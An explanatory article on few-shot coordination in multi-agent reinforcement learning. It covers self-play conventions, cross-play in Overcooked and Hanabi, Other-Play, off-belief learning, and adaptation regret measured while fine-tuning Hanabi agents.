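# Few-shot coordination: how agents learn to work with new partners in a handful of episodes

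## What few-shot coordination means

Few-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn from rewards how to act in a shared environment. An agent meets a new partner with the same goal, and they play the task together for a small number of episodes, each one a complete attempt. The agent succeeds if the two work well together by the end of those episodes, even if the first goes badly. Zhu, Ding and Zhang (2024), in *Multi-Expert Distillation for Few-Shot Coordination*, describe the problem as an extension of ad hoc teamwork, the wider problem of working with unknown teammates without prior agreement. They add the requirement that the agent keep adapting its behaviour over several consecutive episodes.

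The agent under test is the learner. The other member of the team, whether a program or a person, is the partner.

### The task and the policy

Researchers usually describe such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The agents choose their actions separately, each may see only part of the situation, and what happens next depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. For two players, Zhu and colleagues write it as a tuple:

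M = ⟨N, S, {O₁, O₂}, {A₁, A₂}, Ω, P, R⟩

N is the pair of agents and S is the set of world states. At each step, agent i receives an observation Ω(s, i) of state s, drawn from the set Oᵢ, and picks an action from its own set Aᵢ. The world then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), and both agents receive the same reward, a single number R(s, a₁, a₂). Many papers add a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, and the agents then aim to maximise the expected return, J = E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

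A shared reward removes any conflict of interest between agents, but *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that it doesn't show which agent earned the reward and which acted unhelpfully. A learner whose team has just scored zero therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether it played badly or merely played differently from its partner.

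A policy is a rule that takes an agent's history so far (its observations, actions and rewards) and gives a probability for each possible action. In ordinary training, that history resets every episode. Few-shot coordination requires the agent to keep some information between episodes, because otherwise its tenth episode with a partner would go no better than the first.

### Self-play, conventions and cross-play

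The usual way to train a team is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself and the training searches for the joint policy with the highest return. This works well within the team but can fail when a member of one team joins another. An example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game used throughout this literature. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints, each of which names a colour or a rank. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, trained one agent that almost always signals a playable card by hinting its rank, and another that prefers to hint its colour. Each habit is a convention, an arbitrary way of playing together that works only if both sides follow it. When the two agents are paired, a hint can mean "play this" to the player who gives it and something else to the player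 who receives it.

Researchers use cross-play to measure how much a team depends on its conventions. They train several agents separately, pair them with each other and compare the scores with those from self-play. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of getting such agents to play well together the first time they are paired. Cui and colleagues note that agents in that setting may still adapt to each other, but only within the episode.

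The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner. If the partner plays π₂, the best response is the π₁ that maximises J(π₁, π₂). While the partner's policy stays the same, the pair cannot score higher than this, however much the learner practises.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues built the environment that most of the later experiments use, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and take it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever it is facing. Carroll and colleagues scored teams over 400 timesteps.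 Other versions use different recipes. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), for example, the cooks make tomato soup.

The cooks have to coordinate their movements, so they don't block each other, and their plans. Suppose one pot still needs an onion and another holds a finished soup. If both cooks go for a dish, nobody fetches the onion. In the original game, both can see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other intends to do.

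The five standard kitchens, or layouts, differ a good deal in how much the choice of partner matters. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately on each layout and averaged their scores over 500 episodes per pairing. The last column gives cross-play scores for a second set of ten agents, trained from a wider range of starting positions.

| Layout | What the cooks must manage | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play, wider starts |
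|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Taking the jobs that suit each cook's side | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking the way | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | A joint plan, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

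In Counter Circuit, agents lose about five of their eight soups when their partner changes. Clashing conventions don't explain all of this loss, as the last column shows. Gessler and colleagues collected positions that arose when different agents played together, and began training episodes from those positions. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, so they had no chance to agree on conventions with the others, yet most of the loss disappeared. The original agents had failed largely because a new partner's slightly different movements led them into situations they had never seen.

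Broader training beforehand can fix some Overcooked failures that seem to require learning about the partner, which affects how to interpret any Overcooked result about adaptation. Gessler and colleagues therefore built a new version of the game with restricted views and hidden information. In some of its layouts, no fixed policy is enough, and the cooks must work out a protocol as they play.

Results from Overcooked also show why the ceiling has to be set for the particular partner. Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with a model that imitated human players. For comparison, they trained another agent directly with that model, which gives an approximate best response to it. This agent scored lower with the model than self-play agents score with themselves, because the model makes mistakes that no partner can fully make up for. Judged against the self-play score, even this agent would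 seem to have adapted badly.

### Partner pools

Training and testing both need a supply of partners, called a partner pool. The simplest way to make a diverse pool is to repeat self-play with different random seeds, learning methods and network designs. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021) produced more than 100 Hanabi agents this way in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*. A more deliberate way is to train policies to be incompatible with one another, as in LIPO, the method Zhu and colleagues used.

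Some partners stay out of training so that the test can use them as real strangers. These are held-out partners, and not every agent makes a useful one. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, ask for strength, meaning that each partner can reach a high score with somebody, since adapting to a partner that acts at random shows little. They also ask for diversity, which they measure by how badly the partners do with each other. For n partners, with Cᵢⱼ the cross-play score of partners i and j and 25 the highest possible Hanabi score,

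D = 1 − (1 / (n² − n)) Σ Cᵢⱼ / 25,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. A pool whose members all play alike and play perfectly has D = 0. If every mixed pair scores nothing, D = 1.

Training with a pool of partners does not by itself produce an agent that adapts. The common method trains one agent as a best response to the whole pool, and *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that this tends to produce a static generalist, a policy that works tolerably with every partner but does not adjust to any of them.

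### A game with three incompatible blocks

Zhu and colleagues use a very small game that isolates what a few episodes can add. The two players each choose one of six actions at the same time, and then the episode ends. The rows below are the learner's actions, the columns are the partner's, and each entry is the shared payoff.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
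| **2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The actions fall into three blocks, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The players score 1 if they choose actions from the same block, even if the actions differ, and 0 otherwise.

Two agents that train together will settle on the same block and score 1 every time. Agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same block, because the blocks are interchangeable. If each block is equally likely, their average cross-play score is 1/3. In a pool with one partner for each block, every partner scores 1 with agents that choose its block and 0 with the others. This is as diverse as a pool can be, so D = 1 once the formula uses this game's top score of 1 in place of 25.

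Suppose the learner now meets a partner that always plays from the same block, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The learner sees its payoff after each episode but not the partner's action.

In the first episode, the agent has no information about what its partner will pick. Any choice has a 1/3 chance of matching, so the expected score is 1/3.

With probability 1/3 that guess was right, and the learner repeats it in the second episode for a certain score of 1. With probability 2/3 it was wrong, but the failure has ruled out a block. Two remain, and a guess between them succeeds half the time. The expected score is

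1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

By the third episode, the learner has either found the partner's block or failed twice. Two failures leave only one block to try, so the learner scores 1 in either case.

No strategy can average more than 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second, or 1 in the third. A fixed policy, which ignores earlier episodes, averages 1/3 in every episode however it divides its choices, because whatever it gains with one kind of partner it loses with another. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the trained agent also averaged 1/3 in its first episode and could then eliminate wrong actions in later ones.

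This game is easier than most real tasks because the guess most likely to succeed is also the most informative, so the learner never has to give up points to gain information, and a payoff of 0 can only mean the wrong block. With m blocks, the same reasoning gives an expected score of t/m in episode t, so finding the right one of a hundred equally likely conventions by trial and error would take up to a hundred episodes. A learner that could see the partner's action would need just one episode, however many blocks there were. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on how much each one reveals, as well as on the learner's ability.

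### Three things a study has to fix

"Few-shot coordination" covers experiments that differ in what is new to the learner, how many episodes it gets, and what may change inside it.

In most studies, the learner already knows the kitchen or card game thoroughly and only has to learn how a new partner plays it. The environment can also be new, as in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), which varies both. This makes the task harder and the results harder to interpret, since a poor score may come from misreading either the partner or the kitchen.

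The budget is the number of episodes a learner has to adapt to a new partner. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) reports Hanabi results for budgets of 0, 1 and 4 games, while *CooT* (2025) follows Overcooked teams for 50 episodes and finds that its learner improves within the first 15. The budget alone doesn't specify what the learner does with those episodes. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) recommend letting an agent watch ten games that its future teammates play among themselves, then scoring it on a single game with them. They also mention two alternatives, playing ten warm-up games before scoring starts or averaging the score over the first ten games with no preparation. These are quite different tests. In the three-block game, watching the partner's own team play once would reveal the answer, whereas a learner that had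 to play from the start, with every episode counted, would average 2/3 over its first three.

The learner may change its weights, a belief, or only its context. The weights are the numbers inside its neural network, and changing them means continuing to train during the test, as the Hanabi agents of Nekoei and colleagues do. A belief is a set of probabilities over partner types that the learner already knows. In the three-block game, it starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), moves to (0, 1/2, 1/2) after a failure with the first block, and reaches (0, 0, 1) after a failure with the second. The learner in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation* updates a belief in the same way, but over a library of trained policies instead of blocks. Context is the record of past observations, actions and rewards, which a network with frozen weights takes as part of its input. *CooT* and the agent of Zhu and colleagues rely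 on context alone.

All of these could solve the three-block game, but they differ in what they need beforehand and how quickly they adapt. A belief can shift sharply after one episode, but only towards partner types already on the list. Training can in principle adapt the learner to a partner unlike any it has met, though usually in small steps and so slowly. A learner that reads its context must have learned to use past episodes during its earlier training.

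### How the term arose

The idea predates the term "few-shot coordination". *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) studied a robot soccer player that joins a team of strangers, each with its own skills and strategies. It proposed two techniques, one that adapts to the team and one that predicts its behavior. The player evaluated its options over a large number of games, far more than the handful that few-shot coordination allows.

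In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed the problem as a general challenge and named it ad hoc teamwork. Their test draws a task and a competent team at random, replaces one member with the agent being tested, records the score, and repeats with new draws. This measures how well an agent copes with many teammates, but not whether it improves with any one of them. The paper also contains the core of the few-shot problem. Stone and colleagues write that if a teammate plays a fixed strategy in a repeated game, the agent should learn that strategy and play the best response to it.

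Bard and colleagues brought a small interaction budget into the definition with the Hanabi challenge (preprint 2019, journal 2020), which set the goal of playing with unknown partners after only a few games together. Much of the work that followed studied zero-shot coordination instead. In 2021 Nekoei and colleagues tested both in their Hanabi benchmark for lifelong learning, which means learning from a succession of partners without forgetting the earlier ones. They scored each learner before and after a few games of adjustment to its current partner. In language research, *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (2021) used the term few-shot coordination for a speaker that has to adapt its wording to a new listener within a few rounds.

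In a 2023 paper, Nekoei and colleagues made few-shot coordination a setting of its own, with fixed partners, a held-out pool and a measure of the points a learner loses while it adapts. They wanted agents that could play reasonably with a stranger from the start and then quickly improve on their first score.

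## Why judge a partner after practice and not only at first meeting

Nekoei and colleagues turned to few-shot coordination because they doubted that one agent could play well with every competent stranger straight away. They argue that many tasks have several good conventions that don't work with each other, and that a first meeting may not reveal which one the partner follows. Partners in real use often meet again, so the first several episodes are a fairer test than the first alone.

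### Conventions that don't mix

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) treats a convention as a set of strategies that work with one another. Driving on the right is one example, and drivers who do it can avoid each other without knowing where anyone is going. Speaking French is another. Conventions can overlap, as when someone speaks two languages, and some yield higher rewards than others.

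In Hanabi, an agent that plays well with a partner using one good convention can play badly with a partner using another. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tested agents with Rank Bot, which hints by rank, and Color Bot, which hints by colour, like the partners in the previous section. One type of agent averaged 22.81 points out of 25 with Rank Bot but 4.05 with Color Bot. A different agent scored 21.78 with Color Bot, so Color Bot was not a weak player.

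Incompatible conventions would do little harm if partners announced them. A stranger who says "bonjour" has shown which language to use before anything depends on it. In the three-block game, the learner must commit before it has seen anything. Most tasks lie between these cases. Sriraman and colleagues note that even when a partner's early moves reveal its convention, an agent that has to work this out may score lower than one specialised for that partner.

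A first score also depends heavily on which partner an agent happens to get. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, paired 30 self-play Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations. For each pairing, they estimated how often the new partner would choose the same action as the partner the agent had trained with. Scores rose almost linearly with this agreement (correlations between 0.874 and 0.905).

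Researchers on both sides accept most of this. Cui and colleagues, who work on zero-shot coordination, also think it hopeless to expect an agent to play Hanabi well with every strong self-play partner. They therefore narrow the range of partners to those suited to coordinating with strangers. Nekoei and colleagues keep the awkward partners and give the agent time to learn about them.

### Other-Play

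The zero-shot programme tries to remove arbitrary conventions during training, so that partners have none to discover when they first meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers who build agents separately for games they don't yet know. The problem is which learning method the designers should agree on when they can't agree on the policies it produces.

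In a game with ten levers, two players each score 1 if they pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. They have no shared names for the levers. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, so two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and score 0.11 on average. Both players can find the 0.9 lever independently because it is the only one with that score.

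Other-Play reaches this answer through the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. Writing Φ for the set of all symmetries, the method looks for

π* = argmax E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ.

A policy that always pulls one particular 1-point lever earns 1/9 under this objective, because the relabelling makes the partner equally likely to pull any of the nine. The relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, so a policy that always pulls it earns 0.9.

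In Hanabi, the symmetries are the ways of permuting the five colours. Each agent trains with its own random permutation, which stops agents from giving "red" a private meaning. With one learning algorithm, this raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left self-play at about 24. Adding a training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised cross-play to 22.07. Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

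The method needs the designer to supply the symmetries and assumes that all players know exactly the same game. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) questions the second assumption with the example of robots in a disaster zone, which would each have a slightly different picture of the problem.

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also found that several incompatible policies can tie for the best Other-Play score. Suppose the lever game had an eleventh lever that paid 1.8 half the time and nothing otherwise. It would be as distinctive as the 0.9 lever and worth the same on average, so separate training runs could settle on either. A shared rule for breaking ties would solve this, but Treutlein and colleagues object that such a rule is an arbitrary convention, which the zero-shot setting was meant to exclude. Simple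 rules such as alphabetical order can also fail. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The most important assumption in Other-Play here is that the partner's designer also prepared it to play with strangers. A partner trained by self-play will pull one of the nine better levers, so an agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever will score nothing with it, however often they meet.

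### Off-belief learning

Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on breaking a symmetry. One agent in the 2020 experiments used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code is arbitrary, but Other-Play doesn't remove it because permuting the colours leaves it unchanged.

Off-belief learning, the method of the 2021 paper, controls how an agent interprets its partner's actions. The designer picks a fixed policy π₀. During training, the agent reads all past actions as if π₀ had chosen them, but plans ahead as if both players will follow π₁, the policy it is learning. The value of a situation is then

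V(τᵢ) = E[V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from B_π₀(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is what agent i has seen and done, τ is a full history of the game that fits τᵢ, and B_π₀ gives the probability of each such history if π₀ had been playing. If π₀ acts at random, an action shows nothing about the reasons behind it. A hint that a card is green then means only that the card is green, not that it is safe to play. Hu and colleagues use the term "grounded" for play based only on such information.

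A simple game illustrates the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code for the pet. They earn 10 points with their own partner, but about half of mixed pairs have opposite codes and lose 10. Under off-belief learning the light means nothing, so Alice gives up 5 points to remove the barrier and every pair earns 5.

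The designer can repeat the procedure, using the finished policy as the next π₀. Level 1 is grounded, and each later level reads a little more into the partner's actions. Hu and colleagues proved that a given π₀ leads to a single policy in games where players take turns, once the designer has fixed how much randomness the policy keeps. In principle, separately trained agents will therefore match. They must still share a starting policy and a number of levels, and their scores with other partners show how much depends on this:

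| Agent | Separately trained copies | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Imitator of human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-Play does well with Rank Bot because Rank Bot is itself an Other-Play agent. Off-belief learning gives more even results, but no row has good scores throughout. Between levels 2 and 4, the agent gains three points with Color Bot and loses one and a half with Rank Bot. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) states that methods designed to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them. People often use such conventions. Sriraman and colleagues argue that humans tend to follow conventions from their past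 interactions, even where a symmetry-free choice exists.

However, an agent can also learn a partner's conventions from a written description. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) paired Hanabi agents with a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. Off-belief learning at level 4 scored 5.19 with the bot. A program written by the language model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.87, and 20.25 when the model had first read a description of the conventions. The bot scores 21.05 when paired with itself. So when a group has written down its conventions, a newcomer can do nearly as well as a member in the first game. The case for practice is strongest when conventions are unwritten, or when nobody knows which ones a partner has adopted.

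### When the first meeting is what counts

Nekoei and colleagues' examples of everyday cooperation include driving, trade, and work in schools and offices. Coworkers in an office meet repeatedly, while two drivers who meet at a junction usually don't meet again. Hu and colleagues used driving to motivate the zero-shot setting, since cars from several manufacturers meet in unfamiliar traffic every day. A car may gain plenty of experience this way, but almost none of it is about the next car it meets.

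An average over several episodes can also hide a serious early failure. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that avoid a collision by swerving left or right, and that crash half the time when they come from separate training runs. Suppose a safe pass scores 1, a crash scores 0, and the partner always swerves the same way. A learner that guesses once and then remembers which way the partner swerves averages (1/2 + 9)/10 = 0.95 over ten meetings, even though half of all first meetings end in a crash. The robots in this example can also slow down, and a robot that doesn't know its partner should probably do that first.

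With human partners, early failures may reduce trust as well as the score. Nekoei and colleagues cite a study in which Hanabi players strongly preferred a rule-based partner to an Other-Play agent that scored equally well. The players complained of a lack of trust and understanding. Nekoei and colleagues expect adaptive agents to become more like their human partners over time, but concede that people may not like them better.

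Partners therefore meet again in only some uses. Even when they do, the early episodes still matter, and they matter more when a mistake does more harm.

### Unfamiliar situations and real coordination problems

Low cross-play scores can have a simpler cause than the first premise, that good conventions clash. In the original Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues removed most of the loss in score by training agents from a wider range of positions.

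Their Button Game is a small example of the same thing. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. The animal always determines whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so Bob can guess correctly whichever button Alice prefers. Agents trained in self-play still fail when they switch partners, because each Bob has learned only the bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random succeeds with every partner. Bob has no convention to discover in this game, and broader training removes the need for practice.

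Broader training is not enough in OvercookedV2's two "test-time protocol" layouts, where the cooks have different information about the recipe and no reliable way to pass it on. They get a signal when a delivery is correct, and can use it to agree on a code as they play. Agents lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can fall below zero. In the simpler layout, self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play. Training from a wider range of positions raised the cross-play score only to −55, and Other-Play raised it only to −3. Gessler and colleagues concluded that such tasks needed new algorithms that can adapt during play. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, repeat both parts of this critique and build their own tests on OvercookedV2.

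Chirra and colleagues have since solved much of the problem without a new coordination algorithm. They had language models write policies as programs and revise them after trial games in self-play. Programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate runs scored 172 together in the simpler layout and 218 in the wider one. The best earlier cross-play scores were 6 and 23, respectively. Some of the programs signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and set up another within one episode.

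### Adapting inside an episode

These programs count as zero-shot coordinators, although they adapt to their partners. Yu and colleagues write that ad hoc teamwork lets agents change their policies when they meet strangers, whereas zero-shot coordination does not. But a fixed policy can still produce behaviour that changes with every move the partner makes, because it responds to the history so far. Treutlein and colleagues expect the best zero-shot policies to introduce conventions during an episode in many settings, and *Off-Belief Learning* says its method fails to capture this human ability.

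Some methods labelled zero-shot adapt to their partners during play. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) sort recorded Overcooked play into clusters, each representing a type of partner. At every step, their agent compares the partner's action with what each type would have done and shifts weight towards the types that match best. It also returns a little weight to every type, in case the partner changes. With held-out partners it averaged 431 points, compared with 195 for a single best response to the whole pool. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* also infers the partner's intentions and adjusts to them.

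Where an episode ends is partly a matter of definition. If three rounds of the three-block game counted as one episode, the learner that eliminates blocks would, without any change, be a zero-shot agent with an average score of 2/3 per round. The boundary matters when it erases the agent's memory or lets the team start over. In Hanabi, three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, so testing a guess about a partner's hints can ruin the episode. The next game restores the lost lives, and a learner with a memory keeps what it learned.

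Studies can report both kinds of performance, as *CooT* does with scores for the first episode, the first five and the first ten. The lever game shows why a single score is not enough. Suppose three agents see only their payoffs and keep pulling any lever that gives one. Each is paired with either a zero-shot partner, which always pulls the 0.9 lever, or a self-play partner, which always pulls the same one of the other nine levers.

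| Agent | Zero-shot partner, episode 1 | Zero-shot partner, episode 10 | Self-play partner, episode 1 | Self-play partner, episode 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts with the 0.9 lever, then tries the others | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries the nine 1-point levers first | 0 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 |

Telling the three agents apart takes scores from both episode 1 and episode 10. The first two agents score the same in episode 1, though only one of them can learn. In episode 10 the last two score the same, but one of them fails at every first meeting with a zero-shot partner and keeps failing for eight more episodes.

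## Fine-tuning in Hanabi: adaptation that takes far too many games

The simplest way to adapt to a new partner is to keep training while playing with it. In 2023 Nekoei and colleagues measured how quickly this works in Hanabi, using agents trained by self-play and by methods for zero-shot coordination. The agents eventually learned to play well with new partners, but they needed thousands to millions of games, far more than the ten that the original Hanabi challenge had suggested.

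### Why Hanabi players need conventions

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores one point per card placed, up to 25. With two players, each holds five cards that only the other can see. On each turn a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back for each discard or completed stack. The team has three lives and loses one each time a player plays a wrong card.

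Bard and colleagues worked out that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, at most 17 from discards, and four from completing stacks (completing the fifth ends the game). The team needs to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank. Some hints cover several cards, but there are still too few hints to identify every colour and rank, so players have to infer more from a hint than the colour or rank it names.

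The most basic inference is that a hint about a card often means "play it", since there would be little other reason to mention it. Experienced players also use more complex inferences, such as a move called the finesse. Suppose the white 1 is on the table but no red card is. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Carol will probably take it for the white 2, which can. Bob plays between them and can see that Carol is likely to make this mistake. The hint makes sense only if Bob holds the red 1, so he plays his newest card. Carol can then play her red 2, and the team has placed two cards with one hint. If Bob doesn't know the move, Carol plays the red 2 too early and the team loses a life.

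Much simpler hints can go wrong too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* gives an example from a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to get its partner, GPT 5.2, to play a red 1. The hint also covered a yellow 1, which was useless because another yellow 1 was already on the table. Gemini had hinted the yellow card earlier and relied on its partner to identify the red one as new. GPT 5.2 chose the older yellow card instead, following a common human principle that every hinted card will be worth playing at some point.

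### How the agents kept training

All the agents in the 2023 experiment use a form of Q-learning. A network estimates Q(τ, a), the total reward to expect if the agent takes action a after history τ, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the action earns a reward r and leads to a longer history τ′. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error

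(r + γ max Q(τ′, a′) − Q(τ, a))²,

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. In other words, the old estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for what follows. Fine-tuning carries on with these updates from the weights the agent already has, but on games with the new partner.

Nekoei and colleagues compared five kinds of learner. Independent Q-learning (IQL) treats the partner as part of the environment. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the two players' estimates into one team estimate and train them together. Two more combined these methods with Other-Play, and the fifth came from off-belief learning. For each method, the researchers picked one trained agent at random as the learner.

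Each learner then adapted separately to each of five partners, whose policies stayed fixed. Every learner adapted by independent Q-learning, regardless of the method that had produced it, with the same settings as in its original training. Nekoei and colleagues averaged each learner's performance over 1,000 games with each partner, and then over the five partners.

### Strong partners that play differently

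The choice of partners largely determines how hard such a test is. Nekoei and colleagues assembled three sets of five partners. The scores below are for pairs of agents from the middle set, which was used for the main results. The diagonal gives each agent's score with a copy of itself.

| | IQL | IQL + Other-Play | VDN | VDN + Other-Play | Off-belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IQL** | 24 | 19 | 21 | 10 | 8 |
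| **IQL + Other-Play** | 19 | 24 | 16 | 5 | 9 |
| **VDN** | 20 | 15 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| **VDN + Other-Play** | 10 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| **Off-belief** | 8 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 24 |

The strength of partner j is Sⱼ = C∗ⱼ/25, where C∗ⱼ is the best score j can reach with a suitable teammate. A set's strength S is the average of its members' strengths. If we take the diagonal scores as C∗ⱼ, this set has S = (24 + 24 + 24 + 23 + 24)/125 = 0.95. The paper gives 0.94, and the scores in the table are rounded.

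Diversity D depends on the other 20 scores, which average 191/20 = 9.55, so D = 1 − 9.55/25 = 0.62. The other two sets have diversities of 0.48 and 0.78, with strengths of 0.94 and 0.96. Weak play can't explain the low mixed scores of partners this strong, but the scores alone don't show how much is due to clashing conventions and how much to unfamiliar situations.

A single figure for diversity also doesn't show which agents are compatible with each other. The first three agents in the table average about 18 points when paired with each other, while the off-belief agent averages 5 with the other four. A learner trained by IQL therefore starts with a much higher score with this set of partners than one trained by off-belief learning.

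### Adaptation regret

To measure the cost of adapting, Nekoei and colleagues defined adaptation regret. For learner i and partner j over T games, it is

R_T(i, j) = T·C∗ⱼ − E[Σ Cᵗᵢⱼ],

where Cᵗᵢⱼ is the pair's score in game t and the sum runs from t = 1 to T. This is the number of points the pair loses, compared with reaching the ceiling C∗ⱼ in every game.

Suppose the ceiling is 24 and a learner scores 8, 12, 18, 22 and 24 in its first five games. Its regret is 5 × 24 − 84 = 36. A second learner that always scores 17 has a regret of 120 − 85 = 35, which is slightly better. If the first learner keeps scoring 24, its regret is still 36 after ten games, while the second learner's has risen to 70. Regret combines the quality of the first game with the speed of improvement, so the ranking can depend on when the test stops. Nekoei and colleagues warn that a very high or very low starting score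 can dominate regret, and they also report scores at several points during adaptation.

The ceiling can be the highest possible score in the game, the score of the partner's best response, or the partner's self-play score. The main experiments used the highest possible score, 25. Some deals of the cards make 25 impossible, so even a perfect learner would build up regret. A partner that is hard to play with can also dominate the total. But the choice of ceiling doesn't affect which learner has the lowest average regret, since changing it shifts every learner's regret by the same amount. Nekoei and colleagues found that using self-play scores instead made little difference to the average regret per game.

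They also averaged the results across partners using an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This reduced the influence of the off-belief partner, with which most learners began badly. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but IQL's advantage over off-belief learning became clearer.

### What the learners achieved

Continued training eventually worked. With the partners in the table, all five learners ended up averaging between 22 and 24 points, so the partners' conventions were learnable. But the curves run to ten million games. Nekoei and colleagues say a learner needs millions of games to adapt to a partner trained with a different algorithm or network design. In their conclusion, they give a lower figure of at least thousands of games, even with careful tuning.

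The earliest scores they report after adaptation begins are from 20,000 games in, which would take two people more than five years at ten games a day. A million games is close to what some agents use to learn Hanabi from scratch. Bard and colleagues proposed a limit of 100 million turns for research on efficient learning, and an agent called Rainbow reached 20.64 points in two-player self-play within it. That limit is about 1.5 million games if each lasts about 65 turns, as two-player games do in the human data that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released with *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. The fine-tuned agents had already learned the rules and a good strategy, but this seems to have saved them surprisingly little training.

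Off-belief learning, the strongest zero-shot method in the test, did not clearly adapt faster than the other methods. In the two less diverse sets, its learner still scored below the others after 20,000 games, though it had started much lower. The most diverse set gives a fairer comparison, because the off-belief and IQL learners started level. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, and off-belief learning overtook it only after 200,000. Plain IQL and VDN also did better than their versions with Other-Play.

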